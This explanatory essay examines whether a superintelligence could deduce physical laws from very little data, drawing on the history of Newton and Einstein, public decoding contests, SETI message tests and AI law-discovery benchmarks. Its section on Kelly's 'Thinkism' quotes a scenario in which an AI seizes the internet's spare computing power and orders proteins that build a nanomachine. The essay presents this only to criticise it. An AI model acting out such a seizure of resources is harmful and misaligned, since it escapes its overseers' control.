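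Defenders answered that somebody had still made the pictures, so a theory of the world has to allow for beings who build cameras or graphics software and show the results to a machine. Most conceivable laws probably don't allow for such beings. One reader added that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because living things depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics.

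In principle this is good evidence. To use it, though, the machine would have to calculate which laws lead to life, and nobody knows how to do that for laws very different from our own. The evidence is also more informative about matter than about gravity, since Newton's law would hold planets and ordinary stars together almost as well as Einstein's. And the makers may live under different laws from the ones in the picture. In Yudkowsky's story, the makers simulate a universe with three dimensions of space, while their own has five.

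### Which theory is simpler?

Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict the same frames, so seeing them doesn't change the machine's prior odds between the two theories. Readers disagreed about what those odds would be. One argued that Newton's theory seems the obvious default only because people learn it first. Einstein's equation might look just as short as Newton's to a mind that had spent many lifetimes studying curved geometry.

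titotal replied in the discussion that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. He said that someone who had to simulate an apple in a room would use neither theory, and would just program a constant downward acceleration. His opponent objected that this confuses a law that is quick to calculate with a law that is short to state. Physicists consider the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei elegant, although in many cases nobody knows how to compute its predictions.

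The objection is right, but a constant acceleration is shorter to state than either theory, so it remains the preferred explanation. titotal then conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about electromagnetism, but denied that this would help a machine with three pictures.

Another reply was that a superintelligence could weigh a huge number of theories at once, where people manage three or four. The leading theory might then have a probability of only a few per cent, and general relativity could be on the list with a much lower one. This makes Yudkowsky's claim easier to satisfy but less impressive, though a long list is still useful. Suppose the machine considers Newton's theory a million times more probable than Einstein's. If it later learns of an observation that is a million times more likely under Einstein's theory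 than under Newton's, the two become equally probable. Somebody still has to supply the observation, but the machine has avoided the years Einstein spent finding the theory.

In the discussion of *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, people discussed a program that found laws of motion in experimental data. A critic complained that its designers had told it to look for conserved quantities where that advice was sure to help. Yudkowsky agreed that the work did not support his claim about a superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". By the same reasoning, nobody should credit the frames with information that the machine's designers put into its prior.

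### Newton's apple

Newton told friends that a falling apple started him thinking about gravity. *Free fall in KvN mechanics and Einstein's principle of equivalence* (2020) notes that even if the story is true, the theory developed slowly, with help from exchanges with other scientists. Historians disagree about whether he could have had the idea of universal gravity as early as 1666. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) argues that he could have, using a thought experiment that required only what Galileo knew in 1611.

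*A new answer to the Needham Question* (2011) gives the key step: asking how fast somebody would have to throw an object for it to stay at the same height above the ground. An apple falls 4.9 m in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by that much over about 7.9 km. If there were no air, an apple thrown horizontally at 7.9 km a second would therefore never land, but would orbit the Earth as the Moon does.

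The real Moon then provides a test. It is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre and orbits once every 27.3 days, so it accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.0027 m/s², which is 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration. Since 3,600 is 60², the pull falls with the square of the distance. Reaching this conclusion from so few numbers supports Yudkowsky's general view that good reasoners can get by with little data. But the calculation uses the size of the Earth, the distance of the Moon and the length of its orbit, and none of these is in a video of an apple.

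Readers suggested a shortcut to the inverse-square law. In three-dimensional space, an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows as the square of the distance, so its strength naturally falls as 1/r². titotal accepted that this made an inverse-square law worth considering, but asked what evidence the machine had that gravity varied with distance at all. In the 1890s Hugo von Seeliger and Carl Neumann considered a natural rival to Newton's law, a force that fades slightly faster over long distances, and Seeliger remarked that nothing supported the assumption that Newton's formula was exact.

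### What Einstein had to go on

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky presents general relativity as the product of armchair reasoning. He says that Einstein reasoned for years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. If one human could do this, a superintelligence might need even less evidence.

Einstein started with a lot of evidence, most of it old. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes earlier tests of whether an object's inertial mass, its resistance to acceleration, equals the mass on which gravity acts. Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had reached one part in a billion. Einstein also had special relativity, which he had built on Maxwell's equations and on the failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light.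 In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. From 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann taught him the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the previous century.

Einstein made mistakes on the way from there to the final theory. In 1912 he and Grossmann wrote down equations very close to the final ones, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. In 1913 they published a different theory, known as the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"). Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, recounts how Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, used it that summer to calculate the unexplained part of the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had measured about 43 arcseconds a century. (titotal gives 38, which is too low.) Einstein's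 first answer was 1,821, because he had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large and the result depends on its square. With the mass corrected, the theory gave 18.

Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the theory for two more years. He had also checked whether his equations could describe a rotating system, and errors in the calculation had given him the answer he wanted. In September 1915 he found that the equations failed this check. He returned to his ideas of 1912, and on 18 November he presented a calculation that gave 43 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, say his work with Besso undoubtedly helped him do this.

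Yudkowsky's sentence, read closely, is nearly right, since Einstein returned to his earlier approach by redoing his own calculations, not through a new experiment. But Mercury's orbit mattered before it served as a final check. Einstein had known for two years that the theory he then held gave the wrong figure for it, and Weinstein thinks that this failure and the theory's failure over rotation together made him give it up.

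In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was simpler than the *Entwurf*, fitted special relativity more closely and also made all bodies fall alike. It predicted that gravity would not bend light, but nobody had yet tested this. Neither theory gave the right figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit. Weinstein concludes that nobody could have chosen between them on the evidence. Someone who relied on simplicity would have chosen Nordström's theory, which was wrong. A reasoner with three frames of a falling apple has far less evidence than physicists had in 1913.

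Historians have also questioned how much armchair reasoning about simplicity contributed to general relativity. According to *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (2016), several leading historians now think Einstein found his equations largely by a "physical strategy" based on energy conservation, an analogy with electromagnetism and agreement with Newton in ordinary conditions. They suspect that he later exaggerated the role of mathematics to justify the way he was working by then. In a lecture described in *Einstein simplicity*, Einstein himself advised his audience to ignore what theoretical physicists say about their methods and watch what they do. If the historians are right, agreement with Newton was an important guide, and through it the theory drew on two centuries of planetary astronomy.

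Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky. He argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns. A machine that tried only to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none in Newton's theory, and would have explained Mercury's orbit with a hidden planet, as astronomers did. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's 1915 assumptions but could not come up with them. He reports no experiment, though people can test the idea with models trained only on older physics texts.

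Yudkowsky has a good answer to the point about scarce data: Einstein was learning from the other laws of physics, which summarised an enormous number of observations. But this answer makes the apple example harder to defend, because a machine that has seen only three frames has no other laws to learn from.

### Gravity as a massless spin-2 field

Some defenders of the claim rely on a result from particle physics that makes general relativity look almost inevitable. Physicists classify fields by mass and spin. The mass sets the range of the force, and a massless field has unlimited range. Spin describes how a field changes when rotated. A spin-0 field has a single number at each point, a spin-1 field such as electromagnetism has a vector, and a spin-2 field has a symmetric table of numbers. The argument is that a massless spin-2 field that obeys special relativity and interacts with matter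 must behave as general relativity says.

*Lectures on gravitation* (2017) gives an argument for describing gravity with a spin-2 field. Gravity seems to have unlimited range, which suggests that its field is massless. The simplest kind of spin-0 field would not affect light, but gravity bends light. A spin-1 field would make masses repel each other, as like electric charges do, but masses attract, so the next simplest choice is spin 2.

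Such a field must respond to energy and momentum, and its equations are consistent only if total energy and momentum are conserved. Matter alone does not conserve them, because a planet exchanges energy with the gravitational field as it moves. The field must therefore also respond to its own energy. This adds a term to the equations, but that term carries energy too, so it requires another term, and so on without end. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) explains that the infinite series adds up to Einstein's theory. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) traces the idea from Nathan Rosen, who rewrote general relativity as a field in flat spacetime, through Suraj Gupta to Richard Feynman.

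This is a strong argument for Yudkowsky's claim that general relativity is not complicated in an absolute sense. A mind that already knows special relativity and field theory may even find it more natural than Newton's law, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance.

According to Pitts (2019), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, the argument assumes special relativity, the observed bending of light, and a local theory, in which each point is affected only by its immediate surroundings. It also assumes that no part of the field has negative energy, which would make the world unstable. Physicists developed these arguments from 1939 onwards, when they already knew general relativity.

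Even with all these premises, the result is not quite unique. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) points out that there are many ways to make the field interact with itself, and that they may not all lead to the same theory. Pitts points to theories in which the field has a tiny mass, which makes gravity slightly weaker over very long distances. By 1972 physicists thought they had ruled these out, because the theories seemed either to contradict observation or to be violently unstable. Since 2010 new versions have made them look possible again, and their predictions may come arbitrarily close to Einstein's if the mass is small enough.

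A video of a falling apple does not supply the premises either. It does not show that light has a finite speed or that gravity bends light, and a one-metre fall gives no information about whether gravity reaches across a galaxy.

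## What happened when people and machines were tested?

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could deduce physics from three frames of a falling apple, but people have tried easier versions of the task on themselves and on machines. One test was a direct response to *That Alien Message*.

### A file of 2,095 numbers

In June 2022 readers of LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early blog posts, were arguing about whether any realistic mind could do what the humans in the story do. One of them turned the argument into a contest by posting an unexplained binary file that a friend at NASA had supposedly sent. Readers could work together and would win by describing exactly what process had produced the file, ideally with a short program that reproduced it. They had two weeks but needed only two days.

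The file had 16,760 bytes, and an ordinary zip program could shrink it only to 59% of that size. Readers soon noticed that its patterns came in groups of 64 bits. Each bit had a 68% chance of matching the corresponding bit in the previous group, and every eighth byte had one of four values: 63, 64, 191 or 192. These are signs of double-precision floating point, the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers. In this format a final byte of 63 usually means a positive number below 2, and 64 means a positive number of 2 or more. The values 191 and 192 mean the same for negative numbers. Read this way, the file is a list of 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, which begins:

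1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, …

One reader rewrote the numbers as fractions, starting with 13/10, 21/10, −1/2, 13/20 and 21/20, which made it easy to see that some were exactly half of earlier ones. Readers also noticed that many numbers were next to their opposites, as −1.15 and 1.15 are in seventh and eighth place. Others compared distant parts of the file and found that numbers often had simple ratios to numbers about 73% as far from the start. This suggested that the program was making new numbers from its earlier output.

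A reader used these clues to find the rule. The program takes two neighbouring numbers from earlier in the list, x and y, and writes three new ones at the end:

(x, y) → (xy + 1, x − y, y − x)

If x or y is above 2 or below −2, the program writes only x/2 and moves along by one place, which keeps the numbers from growing without limit. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The first two pairs both contain 2.1, which is too large, so the program writes half of 1.3 (0.65) and then half of 2.1 (1.05). The next pair is −0.5 and 0.65. Their product plus 1 is 0.675, and their differences are −1.15 and 1.15. The reader's program was about twenty lines long and reproduced the file bit for bit.

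This result supports Yudkowsky's view of what clever people can do with unfamiliar data. The readers described the file in a few hundred characters without being told what kind of process to look for, while the zip program needed almost 10,000 bytes.

But the contest's author thought it had been too easy. The numbers were in a format every programmer knows, and the file contained every number the program had handled. A scientist normally gets a few measurements of a much larger system. The backstory made one part of the contest harder, because some readers seem to have dismissed the standard format because they assumed aliens would not use it.

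One critic of the story was disappointed by the familiar format, because he had explicitly excluded such formats from his claim that people could not decode an arbitrary file. His main worry was ambiguity. Suppose a file contains 1,209,600 identical bytes, each a pressure reading from a space telescope, taken once per second for two weeks. Even with more readings of the same kind, a reader could not tell whether they came from one sensor or from two that took turns, or whether the unit was kilopascals or pounds per square inch.

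The critic accepted, however, that someone who wants to be understood can write a message that needs very few assumptions to decode. The senders in the story want to be understood, so his objection applies more to the webcam and the apple than to the flickering stars, because a webcam's designers have no reason to make its raw output readable to a stranger.

### Two harder files

The contest's author soon posted a second file, in *Challenge*, and asked for a short program that generates it. The program was about as long as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists. The author expected the puzzle to be extremely hard and said a solution would be a shock. By May 2024 nobody had posted one there.

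In the first file, each number depended simply on one or two earlier numbers, and the format made the boundaries between numbers easy to see. The second program also took nearly ten minutes to run. The author guessed that a faster programming language might cut this to about six seconds. At that rate, someone who had to run every guess to the end could test about 5 million programs a year, enough to cover all 22-bit programs. Few people seem to have tried for long, so the failure is weak evidence about what people can do. But it shows that a short program can produce data that people can't decode with casual effort, even without deliberate encryption.

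The critic then made a file of his own. He had planned to use readings from many different sensors, but he worried that nobody would make any progress, so he used a picture stored in an unusual format. After a 78-bit opening, the bits came in groups of seven, and the last bit of each group was an error check. Four groups made up one pixel, and each pixel recorded only one of three colours, as in a digital camera's sensor.

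One reader worked all of this out in a few sittings and recovered a colour picture of a crystal of the metal bismuth. The critic admitted that he had misjudged the difficulty, because he had not expected that someone could split the bits into groups of the wrong size, skip most of them and still see a recognisable picture. The analysts in Yudkowsky's story make progress in the same way, since people can see some regularity in a picture even when they have the details wrong.

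The result gives less support to the claim about physics. The reader's best compressed version of the file took 712,439 bytes, of which about 465,000 (65%) described random noise that the critic had added to imitate a real sensor. Knowing exactly how the file worked made the result only 809 bytes smaller than rearranging the data and using a good general-purpose compressor. The reader left out the shape of the crystal because a three-dimensional model would have taken more bits than it saved. The reader thought such a model might become worthwhile with dozens of pictures from different angles. A learner who looks for the shortest description of one noisy picture may therefore have little reason to learn about the objects in it.

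The critic's file was not a perfect test either. He had taken the picture from the internet, already compressed in the ordinary way, and the reader pointed out that real sensors do not produce this kind of noise. People who know what crystals look like also have an advantage over a mind that has never seen a solid object.

### Messages from pretend aliens

Astronomers have run similar contests to find out whether humans could read an extraterrestrial message. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, describes one in which he posted a message on Twitter and Facebook in April 2016. The message had 1,902,341 bits, a little under half as many as one of the grids in Yudkowsky's story, and supposedly came from a star 50 light years away. To solve it, people had to answer six questions about the senders, such as how tall they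 were and how long they lived.

The message has 7 × 359 × 757 bits, and all three factors are prime. It consists of seven black-and-white pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page is a frame that shows the size, the next two contain the counting numbers and the primes, and the rest are pictures. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, a solver called collinsmark needed a few hours to solve it. He advised others to open the digits in a web browser and change the window's width. At the right width, neighbouring rows line up and the pages appear. Yudkowsky's analysts use the same regularity to find the row length, but with statistics.

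Heller also told people how large things were, which an ordinary video cannot do. Above each picture he put two very large numbers, one for length and one for time. His unit of length was a version of the Planck length, a tiny distance that physicists calculate from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant. On the page with the first picture, the length was about 1.64 × 10³⁴ units, or 66.3 cm, which is the wavelength of the radio signal. Anyone who noticed this could convert the number above the picture of an alien into a height of 2.45 m. Many people did so without identifying Heller's exact unit, because they could measure everything against the wavelength.

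By the deadline in June, 66 teams had sent in correct solutions. Heller received 305 messages, including questions, requests for hints and insults. In the first eleven days, only 9 of 146 messages contained a correct solution. On 7 May somebody posted a spoiler online, and from that day on 57 of 159 messages did. Heller estimates that about half of the correct solutions were fully independent.

The contest shows that strangers can quickly decode a helpful message, but the contestants had a lot of help. Heller gave hints, and his questions revealed that the message contained a height and a lifetime. He says it remains to be shown whether people would interpret the numbers this way without the questions. The contestants also shared his physics, his number system and his idea of what a picture looks like. He adds that a real message might have several equally plausible readings, a problem the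 scientists in Lem's novel face.

An earlier test, in 1962, had gone worse. The astronomer Frank Drake sent a picture in binary digits to nine colleagues from a conference on extraterrestrial intelligence. Heller reports that only one replied. That colleague had clearly understood that the digits formed a picture, since he sent back one of his own, of an olive in a Martini glass, but most of the original picture's content was hard to interpret. About a year later, an engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur code breakers decoded it.

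Finding the row length is usually the easy part, because people can try every possibility. The message that astronomers beamed from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 has 1,679 bits, the product of the primes 23 and 73, so the bits can fill a rectangle with more than one row and column in only two ways. One of them gives the picture. According to Science News, the message looks like a random mess if the rows have the wrong length. The meaning of a picture is harder to check, because people have no similar list of possibilities to try.

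More recently, the artist Daniela De Paulis had a spacecraft send a simulated alien message to Earth. The SETI Institute says thousands of people joined the online discussion and submitted hundreds of possible solutions, but the message took about a year to decode. Solving it meant treating the picture as the starting position of a cellular automaton and running it, the approach that fails for the humans in Yudkowsky's story. De Paulis's team then asked the public what the result might mean.

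### Machines that look for laws

Programs that recover physical laws from data are older than these contests. Most of them use symbolic regression, which searches through possible formulas for one that fits a table of numbers. Ordinary curve fitting only adjusts the constants in a formula chosen beforehand.

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data*, in which a program analyzed the motion of swinging pendulums, including a double pendulum whose motion is chaotic. The program looked for quantities that stay constant while everything else changes, as energy does. Some formulas, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, are constant for every angle, so they don't describe how a pendulum moves. To exclude them, the program kept only formulas that also predicted how one measured quantity changes relative to another.

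Adam, a robot built by Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth and Cambridge, appeared in the same year. It formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, then chose and ran experiments to test them. In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced *AI Feynman*, a program for recovering textbook physics formulas. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on the motions of the solar system and used symbolic regression to turn what it had learned into a formula.

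| System | Data | Supplied in advance | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Lipson | Motion tracking of oscillators and pendulums | The relevant variables, and the advice to look for constant quantities | Real measurement error | Energy laws and equations of motion |
| Adam | Growth of yeast strains in experiments it chose | A model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes | Real laboratory variation | Matches between genes and enzymes, which the researchers confirmed by hand |
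| AI Feynman | Tables of numbers calculated from 100 textbook formulas | The relevant variables and their units | None in the main test | All 100 formulas; earlier software found 71 |
| Lemos and colleagues | 30 years of positions for the Sun, planets and large moons | Newton's second and third laws, and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction | Very little | The form of Newton's law of gravity, and the masses |

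AI Feynman could recover some of its formulas from as few as ten rows of data. But its designers had given it exactly the quantities that belonged in each formula, and working out those quantities is much of what a mind with a webcam would have to do.

The pendulum program, which Yudkowsky called mostly a rigged demo, had similar help. A LessWrong reader pointed out that its designers had reduced the motion to a few variables and chosen heavy objects and short runs so that air resistance hardly mattered. The reader compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits it needs and being impressed when it finds the last one. A defender replied that the program still did something no human could do by hand in a reasonable time. Both are right, but the reply supports the claim about speed better than the claim about inference.

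Lemos and colleagues' work comes closest to the historical discovery of gravity. Their program worked out the masses by itself, but they gave it Newton's laws of motion and left it to find the force. They also took the positions from NASA's tables, which astronomers produce by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so the program learned from data already cleaned up using known physics.

### Inventing the concepts

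In *AI Feynman* and the work of Lemos and colleagues, people decided which concepts the machine would use. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tried in *AI-Newton* to make a system find concepts such as mass and energy for itself. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes, and added random errors to the measurements. The system started with only positions, distances, spring lengths and times, which it could combine by arithmetic and by taking rates of change.

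AI-Newton begins with simple experiments and reuses what it finds. It can define a ball's velocity as the rate of change of its position, and its mass by how far the ball stretches a standard spring when hung from it. In collisions, it finds that the total kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays the same. This rule fails when springs are involved, so the system searches for a simple term that would restore it and finds the energy stored in the spring. Adding further terms for gravity eventually gives the general law of energy conservation. In runs of up to 1,200 attempts, the system found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and his law of gravitation.

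AI-Newton sometimes defined mass in a second way, by how quickly a ball on a spring oscillates. Because the two definitions always gave the same number, it deleted one as a duplicate. This match is the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, one of Einstein's starting points for general relativity. Nothing in AI-Newton's procedure leads it to look for an explanation of the match.

Fang and colleagues describe AI-Newton as having no prior physical knowledge, which is true only in the narrow sense that nobody gave it the concepts of mass and force. The data came with labels identifying the balls and springs, how they were connected, and which settings the experimenter could change. The system also had a language designed for stating conservation laws and for defining a property by an experiment that measures it. The 46 experiments were arranged so that simple cases isolated one effect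 at a time. A webcam supplies none of this, and AI-Newton did not have to find objects in images.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The systems above were designed to search for formulas. Most modern AI models learn only to predict the next item in a sequence, and people often hope that learning to predict well will lead the models to the underlying laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated many solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. The data contained no noise, and each sequence had 1,000 observations. The model learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

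To find out whether the model had also learned about gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A model that already represented orbits in terms of masses, distances and forces should have needed very few examples to learn this. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers used symbolic regression to find the law behind them, they got a nonsensical formula, which changed from one solar system to another. They concluded that the model used rules of thumb that each worked only for particular tasks.

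They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on sequences of moves tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same legal next moves, even when the pieces were different. This is enough to predict a legal move, but it loses information needed to answer other questions about the board.

The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without knowing the law, even after training on a huge amount of clean data, but weaker evidence that such models *cannot* learn the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the same model and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the bins unrelated codes. The model had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it had learned this only roughly after training on about 20 billion of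 these codes. A model with a distorted map of space can't calculate distances reliably, so it has little chance of finding a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, it predicted orbits well by fitting ellipses to a planet's past positions, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. When they also limited the model to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, and it began to represent the gravitational force instead.

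The third change works because of how Newtonian motion looks over short intervals. If r is a planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

A model can predict the planet's next position from its last two positions and its acceleration, which depends on where the planet is. A mind would use the same calculation to find an apple's acceleration from three frames.

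The experiment shows that an ordinary network can find something like Newton's law if it starts with suitable assumptions, which are much more general than the law. But Liu and colleagues knew which assumptions would help. The assumption that the next state depends only on the recent past is an important part of Newton's mechanics. They also put the Sun at the centre of their coordinates and chose orbits around a single fixed Sun, where the acceleration depends only on position.

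### Laws that are not in the textbooks

Chatbots have read about Newton's laws, so testing them on those laws doesn't show whether they can discover laws themselves. *NewtonBench* (2026), by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, therefore changes the laws. A task might make gravity weaken with some unfamiliar power of distance and adjust the units of the constant so that the equation still makes sense. The model chooses experiments, receives the results and has to state the hidden law. The 324 tasks cover every combination of 12 areas of physics, three levels of difficulty for the equation, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system.

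Zheng and colleagues found that the best language models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, could discover such laws, but their success fell steeply as the surrounding system became more complicated. The models were also very sensitive to noise. The stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run their own code, because they settled on a formula too early and stopped exploring.

The setting still makes the problem easier, because the solver already knows which variables matter in each task, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran all 324 tasks without noise and used another language model to judge whether each answer had the right form. It measured prediction error separately, on 5,000 new inputs. Both measurements are useful because a wrong formula can predict well over a limited range, while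 a badly estimated constant can make a formula of the right form predict poorly.

Another way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to train it only on texts from before the discovery. This would test Zahavy's claim that a language model could not come up with Einstein's assumptions. A model for special relativity would need texts from before 1905, and one for general relativity could use texts up to about 1912. The texts would have to exclude later introductions and footnotes, as well as misdated books. The judges would also need strict rules, because a model that produces thousands of answers may eventually write a sentence that sounds like Einstein, and readers who know the right theory will recognise it when the model could not. It would be better to require the correct equations, or the right figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit. Even a clear success would be weak evidence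 about what a mind could deduce from three frames of an apple, because old physics books already contain the results of centuries of experiments.

Other recent tests leave more of the conceptual work to the machine. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier interactive tests for using familiar laws with altered constants and a known list of variables. Its simulated worlds are stranger, with features such as hidden kinds of particles, forces that change with time, preferred directions in space and extra dimensions. In one type of world, a force fades exponentially with distance, much like the rival to Newton's law that Seeliger and Neumann considered. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), 11 of the 22 worlds are private so that developers cannot prepare for them. The machine starts with some recorded motions and can run experiments, but nobody tells it the force law or that there may be particles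 it can't see.

To succeed, the machine must predict the motion accurately and explain it well. In a world like ours, Vafa and colleagues' model would meet the first requirement but not the second. Researchers also count how many worlds a machine solves at least once in several attempts, which can make it look more reliable than it is. A machine that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If nobody knew the true law, someone would have to work out which of the five answers was right.

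The simulated rooms in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) contain three balls and a grey tile. In the control room, the physics is normal and the tile does nothing. Each of the other 14 basic rooms changes one law. The machine has to explore to find out which law has changed, so it can't assume that everything it sees is relevant. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) judges a machine on how well it forecasts the results of experiments unlike those it has already seen, which is a stricter test than the hidden rows in Yudkowsky's story.

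### Learning the rules of a new game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It tests the ability to learn from few interactions, which is more general than working out physics. A player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Humans can solve every environment.

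At first, the leading AI models could hardly do it. The best score in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, was 0.50%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model what has happened in the game, passes on its moves and manages the record of earlier moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons because it comes from the Standard harness, in which the foundation treats every company's models alike. The Provider Adapter harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

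The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore does not come from a more capable model. A plausible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra could work out most of the rules but lost track of what it had learned during long games. If so, the lower score understates its ability to infer rules, and the higher one depends on OpenAI's help with memory. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while the foundation said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

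Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose from almost zero to more than 60% in less than six months. In March the test looked like strong evidence that AI models could not learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience, but by September it no longer did. Part of the rise may come from training on similar games, and the models had also learned from enormous amounts of other data before they played. Human designers also made the environments so that people could solve them, and the rules are probably much closer to patterns in the models' training data than the physics of an unknown universe would be.

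Players of ARC-AGI-3 can also make a move to see what it does. Yudkowsky's humans could only watch the stars for their first million years, and a mind given only three frames of an apple cannot request more.

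## Can fast thinking replace experiments?

Even a mind that can act on the world has to wait for its experiments to run in real time, and several critics think this would remove most of a fast mind's advantage.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He quotes a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding in a few more. It then orders proteins from online laboratories, and two days later they arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Yudkowsky's humans do almost the same thing at the end of "That Alien Message", also from 2008.

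Kelly thinks people who believe this scenario confuse intelligence with work. Nobody could learn how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which still run at normal speed. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

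His last example goes too far. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle by reasoning from existing theory, and experimenters confirmed it in 2012. The theorists had learned what to look for, but they couldn't know whether the particle existed.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science but still concludes that readers can relax. This doesn't follow from his argument. A month is a long wait for a fast mind but not for the people who built it, and a mind that needed ten month-long experiments in a row would finish within a year.

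### Cavendish's balance

titotal is more concerned with the kind of data a mind has. To learn about one influence, a scientist has to separate it from all the others, usually with equipment built for the purpose. More data of the wrong kind doesn't help. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on tells you hardly more than a toy camera would.

His main historical case is Henry Cavendish's measurement of the gravitational pull between lead balls. In *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798), Cavendish describes a six-foot wooden arm that hung level from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball at each end. The clergyman John Michell had designed the apparatus but died before he could use it. Cavendish placed a lead weight of about 160 kg near each ball, on opposite sides of the arm, so that both weights pulled the arm round in the same direction.

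The pull on each ball was at most one fifty-millionth of the ball's weight. Weight acts straight down, however, and cannot turn a level arm, so the pull only had to twist the wire. If a is the acceleration that the pull would give a ball, and T is the time the arm takes to swing there and back, the arm settles at a distance

d = a × (T/2π)²

from where it started. Cavendish's first wire gave a T of about 30 minutes, and a was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², so d should have been about 16 mm. In his first experiment, he measured about 18 mm. (titotal says that the arm turned by a fifty-millionth of a degree, but this figure is the ratio of the pull to the weight. The arm turned by about one degree.)

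The formula also shows why Cavendish could not speed up the experiment. A stiffer wire that halves T reduces the movement to a quarter, so the observer must read the scale four times as finely. With the first wire, a swing in one direction took 15 minutes, or 28 subjective years for a mind sped up a million times. Better engineering eventually removed part of this difficulty. In 1895 the physicist C. V. Boys beat Cavendish's accuracy with a much smaller balance hung from a quartz fibre.

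The worst disturbance was heat. If one side of the case was slightly warmer than the other, the air rose there and sank on the other side, and this current pushed the arm. Cavendish mentions that the astronomer Cassini could move a compass needle just by standing next to its box, and he blames the same kind of current. He therefore kept everyone out of the room, read the scales through telescopes from outside and moved the weights with a cord and pulley. He also rotated the weights in case they had become magnetised, according to *June 1798* (2008), a short history from the American Physical Society.

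He even tested the rods that held the weights. The first rods were iron, so he took the weights off and moved the rods alone. Their gravity should have shifted the arm by about a fifth of a division on his scale, but it moved by between half a division and one and a half. He suspected magnetism and changed to copper rods, but the arm still moved irregularly, which left a smaller puzzle. He calculated that the iron would have changed his result by no more than a thirtieth.

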